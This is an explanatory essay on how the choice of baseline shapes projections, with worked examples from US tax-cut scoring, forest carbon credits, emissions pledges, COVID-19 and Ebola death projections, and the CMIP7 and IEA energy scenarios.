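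The choice of baseline also had legal consequences. Republicans wanted to use reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority instead of needing 60 votes to advance them. Under the Byrd Rule, such a bill may not increase deficits beyond the period the budget covers, in this case after 2034, unless 60 senators waive the rule. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), a letter about the tax part of the Senate bill, states that this part would increase deficits after 2034 relative to current law. A footnote adds that it would not do so relative to the baseline chosen by the Senate Budget Committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham. With Graham's baseline, a simple majority could make the tax cuts permanent without finding money to pay for them.

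Supporters had a reasonable complaint about the usual method. The Washington Stand quotes Senator Mike Crapo, the Finance Committee's chairman, as saying that Congress counts preventing a tax rise as a cost but assumes that many spending programmes continue after they expire. CBO's rules do contain this inconsistency. Mark Hadley, then CBO's deputy director, explained in a CBO blog post that the law requires the agency to assume that certain programmes costing more than $50 million a year, such as children's health insurance, will continue. He conceded that this makes some extensions look free, though it also makes the deficit projections more accurate because Congress often extends such programmes. "Current law" is therefore partly a forecast of what legislators will do. CRFB's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* defends the exceptions, arguing that a strictly literal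 baseline would sometimes be unreasonable.

The stronger objection to the current-policy baseline is that Congress changed methods between passing tax cuts and extending them. Suppose Congress passes a five-year tax cut that costs $100 billion a year. On a current-law baseline, it costs $500 billion. When it expires, Congress makes it permanent and switches to a current-policy baseline, which puts the cost of the extension at zero. No estimate includes the cost of any year after the fifth. Either baseline would have counted that cost if Congress had used it both times, since a current-policy baseline would have treated the original cut as permanent. House Budget Committee Democrats (2025) made a related complaint, that Graham's baseline rested on "internally inconsistent assumptions about expiring policies".

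Later estimates have added to the confusion.

| Estimate | Baseline | Period | Effect on deficits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO, July 2025 | Current law | 2025–2034 | $3.4 trillion more |
| CBO, July 2025 | Current policy | 2025–2034 | $0.4 trillion less |
| OMB, January 2026 | Current policy | 2025–2035 | $1.4 trillion less |
| CBO, February 2026, with interest and economic effects | Current law | 2026–2035 | $4.7 trillion more |

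OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) calls the $1.4 trillion saving the law's "true budgetary impact" and lists $5.8 trillion of tax relief on a separate line. Combined, the two lines amount to about $4.4 trillion in additional deficits.

CBO's own figure rose from $3.4 trillion in July to $4.7 trillion in February. The July figure was what CBO (2026) calls a conventional estimate, which leaves out interest on the extra debt and the law's effects on the economy. The February figure includes both and covers a slightly different period, so the increase doesn't mean that the law became more expensive.

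As with the fuel duty, current law is the better comparison for legislators deciding how to vote. Current policy is more useful to a family wondering whether its taxes will change next year, but it can't show that keeping the tax cuts is free.

### When the seller sets the baseline

Congress argued over its baselines in public, but developers who sell forest carbon credits have often set their own, and they earn more if the baseline is high.

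Suppose a developer protects a large forest in which each cleared hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The developer's baseline assumes that farmers would clear 2,000 hectares this year without the project. They actually clear 500, so the developer sells credits for saving 1,500 hectares, or 600,000 tonnes. If the farmers would have cleared only 800 hectares without the project, the real saving is 300 hectares, or 120,000 tonnes. An airline that buys all the credits to cancel out 600,000 tonnes of its own emissions has cancelled only a fifth of them. The airline has little reason to object, because a generous baseline also increases the supply of credits and lowers their price.

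In 2020, Thales West and colleagues tested the baselines of 12 projects in the Brazilian Amazon. For each project they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas with a similar history of deforestation, and used later clearing in those areas to estimate what would have happened without the project. In their baselines, the developers had consistently projected more deforestation than occurred in the controls. West and colleagues attributed part of the gap to a fall in deforestation across the Brazilian Amazon in the projects' early years, so an honest developer could have made a reasonable projection and still sold too many credits.

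In 2023 West and other colleagues applied the method to 26 projects in six countries. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than their developers claimed. Verra, which certifies many of these credits, objected to the study, as did a group of scientists and people working on forest projects. They argued that some comparison areas faced different pressures than the project areas did, and that the satellite data were unreliable for some types of forest.

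Those objections could well change the conclusions about particular projects, because a synthetic control is also an estimate. But it has one clear advantage over a baseline that a developer fixes in advance. If new laws or lower beef prices reduce deforestation across a whole region, deforestation also falls in the comparison areas, and the developer gets no credit for the decline.

National governments have a similar incentive when they promise to cut emissions to some percentage below business as usual. Suppose the car country emits 100 million tonnes today and promises to be 20% below business as usual in year ten.

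| Business-as-usual projection for year ten (million tonnes) | Emissions allowed by the pledge (million tonnes) | Change from today |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (current policies) | 96 | 4% lower |
| 135 (no policy) | 108 | 8% higher |
| 150 (an inflated projection) | 120 | 20% higher |

In the last row, the government keeps its promise without adopting any new policy, because its current policies already lead to 120. Someone who knew only that the government had promised a 20% cut could not tell the three pledges apart.

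A baseline can be too high by accident. Grant and colleagues warn that modellers who underestimate how fast clean technology is improving will project too many emissions, and that governments may then set weak targets. They also note that some countries have said they might revise their baselines later, which could weaken their pledges. A fast-growing country has a good reason to prefer a target set against a baseline, because it can't be sure how large its economy will be. If its government also states the resulting emissions level in tonnes, other countries can check whether it has kept its pledge. The Paris Agreement encourages countries to move away from baseline targets.

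### Urgency without the worst case

Some campaigners might accept an exaggerated baseline if it persuaded people to support climate policy, but the evidence that it would is mixed. In the Spanish experiment with temperature graphs, showing people more warming did not increase their support. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2011 that dire messages could make people more sceptical about global warming if they believed strongly that the world is just. Messages that ended with possible solutions did not have this effect.

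A much larger experiment found that fear could help or hurt, depending on what people were asked to do. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported testing 11 interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A message designed to arouse negative emotions increased people's willingness to share climate information more than any other intervention, but it made them less willing to do a tedious task that funded tree planting. None of these experiments compared an extreme baseline with a moderate one, so they can't settle whether RCP8.5 helped or harmed support for climate policy, but they give little reason to think that dropping it would reduce that support much.

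The table of costs and benefits supports Hausfather and Peters's worry that the worst case makes cutting emissions seem harder than it is. When cuts were expensive, the policy's benefits exceeded its costs against a baseline of 2.9°C but not against one of 4.7°C. Outcomes could also be worse than projected under a moderate scenario, because the climate may respond more strongly to emissions than in scientists' central estimate.

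The choice of baseline affects the value of a whole policy more than the value of cutting one more tonne of emissions. If damage is proportional to the square of warming, replacing a 4.7°C baseline with a 2.9°C one reduces the total benefit of holding warming to 2°C by about three-quarters, but reduces the harm from one extra tonne emitted along the baseline path by less than two-fifths.

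## What happens when people respond to a "do nothing" projection?

The analysts in the car country assumed that drivers would not react to their projection. Suppose instead that the projection of 120 million tonnes makes the evening news, and so many people buy smaller cars that emissions reach only 112 million without any new tax. If the analysts had meant the 120 million as a forecast, it would have been self-defeating, meaning that publishing it helped make it wrong. But if they meant it as a projection for a country where nobody changes their habits, that condition was not met, and the 112 million neither confirms nor refutes the projection.

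This is easy to forget when the projection is about deaths. Critics point out that far fewer people died than the modellers projected, and defenders answer that the warning worked. The death toll alone can't show which side is right.

### 510,000 deaths

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London, led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The team simulated the populations of Great Britain and the United States person by person. The simulated people lived in households, went to school or work, and met others in the wider community. At the start, each infected person passed the virus to 2.4 others on average. In the simulation without countermeasures, the virus infected 81% of the population and killed about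 0.9% of those infected.

Multiplying Great Britain's population of about 65 million by the rounded infection and fatality rates gives roughly 470,000 deaths. The simulation gave 510,000, and 2.2 million for the United States. Changing the reproduction number from 2.4 to values between 2.0 and 2.6 gave British totals from 410,000 to 550,000. These totals left out any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, although projected demand for critical care beds peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

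The projection assumed no control measures and no spontaneous changes in people's behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that significant spontaneous changes were "highly likely" even if governments ordered nothing, and they called the combined condition "unlikely" in the sentence that introduces the results. But by the end of that paragraph, where the 510,000 figure appears, they had shortened the condition to "an unmitigated epidemic", and in their charts they labelled the line "Do nothing".

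BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported the next day that more than half a million people could die in Britain "with no mitigating measures at all". This leaves out the projection's other condition, that people would not change their behaviour on their own. The Imperial team made a similar omission ten days later in *Report 12* (2020), its global projection. The summary mentions the absence of "interventions or spontaneous social distancing", but the sentence with the headline figure of 40 million deaths mentions only interventions. The British government's scientific advisers were better informed than newspaper readers, since the version of *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions* prepared for them includes the word "unlikely".

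BusinessLIVE also gave a figure of 250,000 deaths under the government's previous plan, which relied on isolating suspected cases at home. Britain already had a policy, so the 250,000 was something like a current-policies scenario and the 510,000 a no-policy baseline. Ministers probably needed the comparison with the previous plan more. In the main simulations, the strictest package (isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing everyone and closing schools and universities) kept deaths over two years to between 8,700 and 39,000. That was 470,000 to 500,000 fewer deaths than with no action, but 210,000 to 240,000 fewer than under the previous plan.

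### Refuted in March, vindicated in June

On 26 March 2020 the Daily Wire, a conservative American website, claimed in a headline that Ferguson had drastically revised the model. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, called the claim "patently false". It quoted a statement that the estimate without the interventions was still up to about 500,000 British deaths. The original tables already included totals below 10,000 for the strictest measures, so expecting far fewer deaths under a lockdown was not a revision.

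*COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink*, a critique of lockdowns, wrongly describes the 510,000 deaths as due by mid-April. Ferguson and colleagues expected hospitals to run out of critical care beds in April, but they expected daily deaths to peak after about three months. A reader who believed the earlier date would have thought the projection had failed within weeks, whatever the government or anyone else did.

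The claim that the projection had been vindicated came in June. Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) describes a later Imperial estimate that 3.2 million people in 11 countries would have died by 4 May without measures such as closing businesses. On that estimate, the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives, including 470,000 in the UK. Seth Flaxman, an Imperial statistician, told the BBC that "Lockdown averted millions of deaths". By then the UK had recorded more than 40,000 deaths, according to Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. Adding the 470,000 gives about 510,000, the number of deaths projected in Report 9.

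The match is a coincidence. The later estimate counts deaths only up to 4 May, seven weeks after Report 9 came out. Daily deaths in Report 9's simulation would still have been rising then, so the two models describe epidemics that spread at quite different speeds. Researchers also had to calculate the 470,000 by subtracting actual deaths from the deaths in a modelled Britain without restrictions, so using it to confirm Report 9 means checking one counterfactual against another.

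### What people do without orders

*The effectiveness of Non-pharmaceutical interventions in reducing the COVID-19 contagion* (Galanis, Di Guilmi and colleagues, 2021) found that physical distancing in the UK rose before the official measures began and fell soon afterwards. The researchers estimated how people responded to the number of confirmed daily cases and built that response into an epidemic model. They point out that the models that informed government policy assumed that official measures reduced transmission. Under that assumption, the effect of people already staying at home is counted as an effect of the lockdown.

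A textbook formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter:

*share infected = 1 − e^(−R × share infected)*

Here *R* is the number of people each case would infect if nobody were immune, and the exponential term is a person's chance of escaping infection throughout the epidemic. The formula assumes that people mix at random. The table applies it to 65 million people and a fatality rate of 0.9%, with invented levels of voluntary caution.

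| Voluntary cut in contacts | R | Share eventually infected | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 88% | 510,000 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 73% | 430,000 |
| 40% | 1.44 | 54% | 320,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 31% | 180,000 |

(The top row matches Report 9 partly by luck, since the formula infects more people than the simulation did.)

Suppose a lockdown holds deaths to 50,000. It saves 460,000 lives if nobody would otherwise have reacted, but 270,000 if people would have cut their contacts by 40% anyway. The lockdown's economic cost is also lower if people would have reacted anyway, because some restaurants would have been empty without it. Someone who takes the lives saved from the first row and the economic cost from the third is comparing the lockdown with two different baselines.

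People also adjust their caution as the number of deaths changes. If they cut their contacts by 10% for every 100 deaths a day and *R* is 2.4, infections stop growing when contacts have fallen by 58%, which happens at about 580 deaths a day. If deaths go higher, people become more careful, and if deaths fall, they relax and infections pick up again. Ignoring delays and growing immunity, the result is a long plateau instead of the single sharp peak in the "Do nothing" chart.

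Voluntary and official action are hard to separate exactly. When the British government toughened its policy on 16 March, its measures included advising older people with health problems to isolate, but following that advice was voluntary.

A baseline in which nobody reacts is physically possible, but it is hard to make its assumptions consistent with each other, as the IPCC expects of a scenario. Four-fifths of the country catch the virus and hospitals have thirty patients for every critical care bed, yet people keep going to the pub as usual. The baseline resembles an engineer's calculation of where a car would end up if the driver never braked, which is useful for deciding how strong to make a crash barrier but is a poor guide to where cars usually stop.

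The better baseline for judging a lockdown is a country where the government orders nothing and people protect themselves as they see fit. Such a country could exist, but it is harder to model because the result depends on how frightened people are and whether their employers let them stay at home.

The actual toll could exceed the "do nothing" figure. Ferguson and colleagues left out the effect of overwhelmed hospitals on deaths, and some reactions, such as fleeing an infected city, can spread a disease further.

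### 1.4 million cases of Ebola

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). It projected about 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015 without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour. Officials were probably missing many cases, so the team also multiplied the total by 2.5, which gave 1.4 million.

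Most of that comes from repeated doubling. The team expected about 6,000 reported cases in Liberia and 2,000 in Sierra Leone by 30 September. Cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. Taking the middle of each range, the 112 days to 20 January allow 6.4 doublings in Liberia and 3.2 in Sierra Leone:

*6,000 × 2^6.4 + 2,000 × 2^3.2 ≈ 507,000 + 18,000 = 525,000*

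That is close to the published 550,000 cases, nearly all of them in Liberia, which had 4.3 million people. Corrected for missed cases, the projection implies that well over a quarter of Liberians would have caught Ebola while families kept burying their dead as they had in August.

Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that a spontaneous change in burial practices, among other things, could alter the trend, and suggested that it might be more appropriate to limit projections to about three months. The January figure was a projection nearly five months past their last data.

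The whole epidemic, including Guinea, ended with about 28,600 recorded cases. The comparable projection was 550,000, about 19 times the recorded total. Using the 1.4 million figure instead would exaggerate the gap to almost 50 times, because that figure includes an allowance for unrecorded cases and the recorded total does not.

CDC never presented the figure as what it expected to happen. Its *Questions and Answers* (2014) said the agency could not guarantee the estimates' accuracy and called them "a warning and a call to action". The announcement, carried in Infection Control Today's *CDC develops new modeling tool*, added that the numbers used August data, left out the American relief effort already under way, and "do not reflect current conditions". The "do nothing" condition had therefore started to fail before the projection came out.

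This also makes it hard to credit the projection with the outcome. Governments had announced help before the paper appeared, and people in Liberia could see the epidemic for themselves. The projection may have brought more help sooner, but the fall in cases doesn't show that it did.

In January 2015, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) defended the projection, explaining that the earlier estimates had looked at what could happen "if nothing were done". Since then, according to CDC, more patients had gone to hospital or isolated effectively at home, burials had become safer, and people had changed their behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but the team had modelled a limited response. In its runs for Liberia, about 10% of patients were in treatment units at the start, and another 8% were in settings that reduced the risk of transmission. The projection held this existing response constant,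 whereas Report 9 assumed no response at all. *Questions and Answers* also used "baseline" for CDC's best estimate of future cases, which is a forecast.

emptywheel's *Ebola outbreak finally receding in Sierra Leone* (2015), a blog post, called CDC's modelling "incredibly accurate" when the count stood at about 21,000 cases. That can't refer to the 550,000. It can only refer to runs that included interventions, and those varied widely. In one, the epidemic was almost over by 20 January. In another, where the response began two months later than planned, there were more than 10,000 new cases a day by then. With a range like that, it would be surprising if no run came close.

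*Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* let hospital admissions and safe burials change over time, and contrasted this with CDC's approach. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* forecast an increasingly severe epidemic with no peak before the end of 2014, and concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop it. Weekly cases in Liberia had fallen by early January 2015, so the forecast of no peak was wrong there. The conclusion about contact tracing and infection control could still be right, because aid workers and communities did much else.

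### Testing the condition afterwards

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened in Britain in spring 2020 if people had ignored the virus, but they can test some of the assumptions behind the "do nothing" projection separately, as they can with emissions baselines.

The computation is the easiest part of a projection to check. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides files for reproducing Report 9's tables, which CODECHECK, a scheme for checking that research code runs, has certified. The certificate is evidence that the code produces the published results, but not that its assumptions about people were right.

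The first days of a projection are also informative, because people have had little time to respond. Meltzer and colleagues compared their Ebola model with counts from 11 to 16 days after their data ended and found it was 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. Both errors are small, but if the Liberian one came from the growth rate and kept compounding, the projection would have been about three times too high by 20 January even if nothing had changed.

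Some assumptions depend much less on behaviour. Staying at home changes how many people catch a virus, but has little effect on how deadly it is for a person of a given age. Antibody surveys can show how many people have had the disease, and so what share of them died. Ferguson and colleagues put the fatality rate between 0.4% and 1.4%. Scaling their projected British deaths in proportion gives about 230,000 to 790,000, a much wider range than the one from varying how many people each case infects.

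In *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, distinguishes risks that people have reduced from risks that turn out to have been smaller all along. If fewer people died of COVID-19 because people stayed at home, they reduced the risk. If a survey showed that the virus was less deadly than modellers had thought, the risk was smaller all along, and Report 9's projection would have been too high even for a country that did nothing. Ord's own example of a reduced risk is emissions falling below business as usual, but that is only partly right if the comparison is with RCP8.5, which was an unlikely baseline from the start.

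The behavioural part of the condition is harder to test. Records of people's movements can show what they did before any order took effect. Researchers can also compare places where help arrived at different times. *Temporal Changes in Ebola Transmission in Sierra Leone* (Camacho, Kucharski and colleagues, 2015) reports that more treatment beds opened in December 2014 and new cases fell in many areas. If cases had fallen first where beds opened first, that would be evidence that the beds helped. If they had fallen everywhere at once, a change in behaviour would be the likelier explanation. But officials tend to send beds where the epidemic is worst, so this comparison could mislead.

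These methods work best for scenarios close to something that happened. They can help estimate how many people would have died if the UK had locked down two weeks later. They are much less useful for estimating what would have happened if nobody had reacted at all, because researchers have no example of that to study.

### Forecasts that include the response

The British government later added a note to a paper that Imperial College London (2020) had produced two weeks before Report 9. According to the note, the paper considered a "reasonable" worst case for planning, and readers should not take it as a forecast of what was most likely. The warning is useful, but the note gives no indication of what was likely.

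In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years. This estimate already assumes that people will make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grow. If people carried on with business as usual, Ord thinks the risk would be about twice as high, or one in three. Ord preferred the lower number as the headline because the higher one would overstate the chance that a catastrophe actually happens.

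Ord's figure of one in six is a forecast that already includes the response he expects. The difference between one in three and one in six is his estimate of how much that response reduces the risk. Anyone who starts from one in six and then subtracts the benefit of the same efforts counts that benefit twice.

Both numbers are rough. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that each estimate in the book's table of risks could easily be three times too high or too low, and suggests that even this may be overconfident. The numbers for responding and not responding differ by a factor of two, which is smaller than that margin. That ratio could still be about right, since many errors would affect both numbers in the same direction.

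In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecast therefore excludes one possible response, which they urge in the same post.

A forecast that includes people's response can still defeat itself. If the Imperial team had published only the toll it expected under a strict lockdown, some people would have asked why the country needed a lockdown for a disease that killed so few. If enough of them had stopped complying, the forecast would have been too low. Ord's one in six has the same weakness if readers find it reassuring and leave efforts to reduce the risk to someone else. To avoid this, a forecaster has to predict how people will react to the forecast and find a number that would still be right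 after they had read it.

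## Do current-policies scenarios solve the problem?

A baseline that starts from existing laws includes the measures governments have already taken, which a no-policy baseline leaves out. Climate modellers took this approach for CMIP7, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose outlooks many governments and companies rely on, revived a similar scenario in 2025. The new baselines are much closer to the real world than RCP8.5 was. But a future in which no government changes its climate policy for 75 years is also unlikely, and some people already read these scenarios as forecasts.

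### Rolling policy back, keeping it or adding to it

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios. Earlier sets included worlds with no climate policy, but the new set starts from the policies of 2025, and its scenarios differ in whether governments weaken, keep or strengthen them. They judged that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", given the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. They use "plausible" to mean having a non-negligible chance of happening, which they admit is a subjective judgement.

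The High scenario has the highest emissions that Van Vuuren and colleagues considered plausible. In it, governments abandon climate policies, countries stop cooperating on the environment, and solar and wind power stop getting rapidly cheaper, perhaps because materials run short. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that High is "clearly" neither business as usual nor the no-policy reference for the other scenarios.

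Repealing a policy doesn't put a country where it would have been if the policy had never existed. If the car country abolished its fuel duty tomorrow, people would still own the small cars they had bought because of the duty, and manufacturers would still know how to build them. A worldwide rollback of climate policy would likewise start from today's solar panels, which subsidies helped to make cheap.

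In High, the world also burns considerably more fossil fuel than today's known reserves contain, though less than the wider estimates of what is in the ground. One of the two sources the designers cite here is Rogner's 1997 paper, which was the origin of the cheap coal assumed in earlier baselines. The old criticism still applies, but it matters less because High's total carbon dioxide emissions from 2024 to 2100 are only half those in SSP5-8.5.

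The Medium scenario keeps the policies of 2025. Its designers call it a benchmark and say nobody should consider it "most likely". Two other scenarios follow High or Medium for a few decades before governments cut emissions steeply. In the remaining three, governments start cutting sooner. Low is likely to keep warming below 2°C throughout. Very Low and Low-to-Negative both pass 1.5°C and are designed to return to it by 2100, but Low-to-Negative exceeds it by more and then removes much more carbon dioxide from the air.

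As in earlier rounds, the pathways leave out damage from warming, to avoid double counting and patchy coverage. This weakens the claim that High is plausible. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they judged its plausibility on the assumption that climate change has no impacts, and that this matters most for the scenarios with the most warming. It isn't clear whether the omission makes projected emissions too high or too low. Damage could reduce emissions by shrinking the economy, or increase them by leaving countries too poor to replace their coal plants.

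The omission also makes some storylines slightly odd. In Medium-to-Low, governments act partly because the effects of climate change have become more visible, yet the modelled economy doesn't suffer those effects. The emissions path still works because modellers can impose the policies anyway. Van Vuuren and colleagues encourage modelling teams to produce further versions that include the damage.

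### How to freeze a policy until 2100

The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are officially implementing. It leaves out their pledges under the Paris Agreement and their net-zero targets unless policies back them up. Its emissions in 2030 are therefore higher than they would be if every country kept its pledge.

Many policies have an end date or a target for a particular year, often 2030, so modellers have to decide what happens afterwards. In Medium, policies stay in place after their announced period, and nothing is added. In the car country, the fuel duty would therefore continue after year four, giving 120 million tonnes rather than the 130 million if it lapsed.

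Modellers can still interpret "stays in place" in different ways. Suppose a law requires clean sources to supply 50% of a country's electricity by 2030, up from 40% in 2025. One modeller could hold the share at 50% for the rest of the century, while another could continue the increase of two percentage points a year, which would make all electricity clean by 2055. Modelling teams have developed several methods for extending policies beyond 2030, and the choice of method could easily affect the results for 2100 more than the details of the original law.

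Van Vuuren and colleagues describe the assumption both as "policy effort" continuing at its current level and as current policies staying in place while governments add no new ones. In the car country, a duty fixed at today's rate led to 120 million tonnes, while constant effort led to 111 or 118, depending on how the analyst measured effort. The designers probably meant the fixed version, since they describe policies as "frozen as of 2025" in their summary of the set.

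In the Medium scenario, only climate policy stays fixed, while technology, incomes and other kinds of policy continue to change. According to Hausfather, the population peaks at 10.1 billion around 2080. Modellers have lowered their projections of income per person in 2100 by 10 to 25% in most of the storylines, which partly addresses Burgess and colleagues' complaint that older baselines assumed too much growth.

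In the Medium scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions fall by about a fifth, from 43 billion tonnes in 2026 to 34 billion at the end of the century. A reader who assumes that the scenario holds emissions at today's level would therefore overestimate them. The same assumption led readers to underestimate emissions in most older baselines, because those rose.

### How much warming

Modellers released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. Hausfather ran the data through a simple climate model in 841 versions, which differ in how strongly the climate responds. The table gives the middle result for each scenario and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results. (Articles from earlier in 2026 give slightly different figures because they used provisional emissions.)

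| Scenario | Climate policy | Total CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until mid-century, then steep cuts | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Frozen as of 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Close to Medium until 2040, then cuts | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Strengthened to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
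| Low-to-Negative | Strengthened later, then large removals | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Strengthened as fast as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

In the same model, SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.7°C. Hausfather also compares the highest scenarios of four generations, and in that comparison SSP5-8.5 leads to 4.6°C, with a range of 3.5 to 6.2°C. The highest scenarios of the previous three generations all led to between 4.6 and 4.9°C, so High, at 3.3°C, is the first to lower the top of the scenario range. Part of the drop reflects corrected assumptions rather than real progress.

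The top scenario, High, has less warming than SSP5-8.5, so an economist who wrongly treats it as business as usual will still exaggerate the benefit of climate policy, but by much less. If climate damage again grows with the square of warming, a policy that holds warming to 2°C avoids 1.6 times as much damage measured from High as from Medium. The equivalent figure for SSP5-8.5 is 4.1 times.

The Medium scenario can still produce a very warm world. Its range extends to 3.9°C, well above the middle result for the High scenario, and it has about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100. Someone who wants to study 4°C of warming can therefore start from today's policies and assume that the climate responds strongly.

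In earlier CMIP rounds, ScenarioMIP gave every climate model the same carbon dioxide concentrations. For CMIP7, the organisers want models that can simulate the carbon cycle to calculate concentrations from emissions, so if forests and oceans absorb less carbon as the world warms, more carbon dioxide will stay in the modelled atmosphere. Van Vuuren defended RCP8.5 in 2019 partly because such feedbacks could raise forcing even if people emitted less. Researchers should now be able to study some of these feedbacks directly, without using extra coal as a stand-in, but only those the models include.

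### What the new set cannot measure

The CMIP7 High and Medium scenarios differ in more than policy, so subtracting one from the other would not isolate the effect of policy. High uses SSP3, a storyline about a poor and divided world, while Medium uses SSP2, in which social and economic trends broadly continue. The two also come from different integrated assessment models. Attributing the whole difference to policy would repeat the mistake made in comparing RCP8.5 with RCP4.5.

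Van Vuuren and colleagues chose SSP3 for the High scenario because its people would find it harder to adapt, which makes it more interesting for impact studies. Modellers had also tried SSP5, the rich world behind SSP5-8.5, and got similar or slightly higher emissions. SSP3 was a sensible choice for studying risk, but some of the extra harm in High will come from poverty, and stronger climate policy alone would not remove that harm.

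The Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low and Low-to-Negative scenarios all use SSP2, so comparisons among them are fairer, though each still comes from a different model. The organisers plan to keep the alternative versions of each scenario in a database. A researcher who finds Medium and Low versions from the same model, with the same storyline, can estimate the effect of the extra policy much more accurately.

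No scenario in the set can show what climate policy has achieved so far, because none describes a world that never had any. Updating a current-policies baseline also hides what earlier policies achieved. Once the car country adopts its tax, its new current-policies scenario shows 105 million tonnes in year ten. Analysts should measure the next policy against that figure, but a minister who wants to know whether the tax was worthwhile still needs the old figure of 120 million.

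### Two baselines at the energy agency

The IEA publishes two scenarios that people commonly use as baselines. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'*, explains that the Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in law or in force. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that are firmly developed but not yet in force, without assuming that governments will meet all their pledges. For the car country, the Current Policies Scenario would be close to the frozen-duty figure of 120 million tonnes. The Stated Policies Scenario would be close to the 113 million tonnes with the scrappage scheme, if the IEA considered the scheme firm enough to include.

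Evans adds that the Current Policies Scenario amounts to assuming that every government abandons its plans. This accurately describes the scenario's condition, but an analyst can leave out a plan because nobody knows what the final law will contain.

The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario after 2019. By 2024, all three of its remaining scenarios showed oil demand peaking before 2030. Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025) reports that the Current Policies Scenario returned in November 2025 with no peak in oil demand, which rises from 100 million barrels a day in 2024 to 105 million in 2035 and 113 million in 2050. In that year's Stated Policies Scenario, oil demand still stops growing this decade, according to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025).

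The IEA revived the scenario during a political dispute. According to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*, some Republicans had complained that the agency discouraged investment in fossil fuels by publishing scenarios in which demand peaked early. Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030* quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the projected peaks "nonsensical", and notes that the United States contributes more to the agency's budget than any other member. The IEA said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over.

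Given the timing, political pressure was probably part of why the agency published the current-policies scenario, but that doesn't make the scenario less useful. A finance minister who wants to know what a planned fuel-economy law would do needs a baseline without that law, regardless of who asked for the baseline. It would have been worse if the agency had replaced the Stated Policies Scenario instead of publishing both.

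The agency's *World Energy Outlook 2025* explains that the two scenarios differ in their assumptions about technologies as well as policies, and that new technologies spread at different speeds in each. If electric cars catch on more slowly in the Current Policies Scenario partly because the modellers are more cautious about chargers or batteries, only part of the extra oil demand is due to the missing laws.

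### The 2026 outlook

The agency kept both scenarios in November 2026, after nearly nine months of war with Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It called the disruption the largest energy shock in history, but Evans reports that the main scenarios changed little from the year before. This is partly to be expected, because they include only policies that governments have adopted or firmly developed, and legislatures take time to respond to a war.

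The agency therefore added an Additional Response Case, in which worries about energy security lead to faster electrification and greater efficiency. Oil demand in 2035 is 4.4 million barrels a day lower in this case than in the Stated Policies Scenario, according to *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

| Scenario | Edition | Oil demand in 2035 (million barrels a day) | What the additional response saves |
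|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 2025 | 105 | 8 |
| Stated Policies | 2026 | just over 101 | 4.4 |
| Additional Response Case | 2026 | 97 | – |

The top row comes from the previous year's outlook, so the comparison is approximate. The oil saving attributed to the additional response is nearly twice as large when measured from the Current Policies Scenario as when measured from the Stated Policies Scenario. About half of that larger saving comes from the plans and technology assumptions already in the Stated Policies Scenario, not from the additional response.

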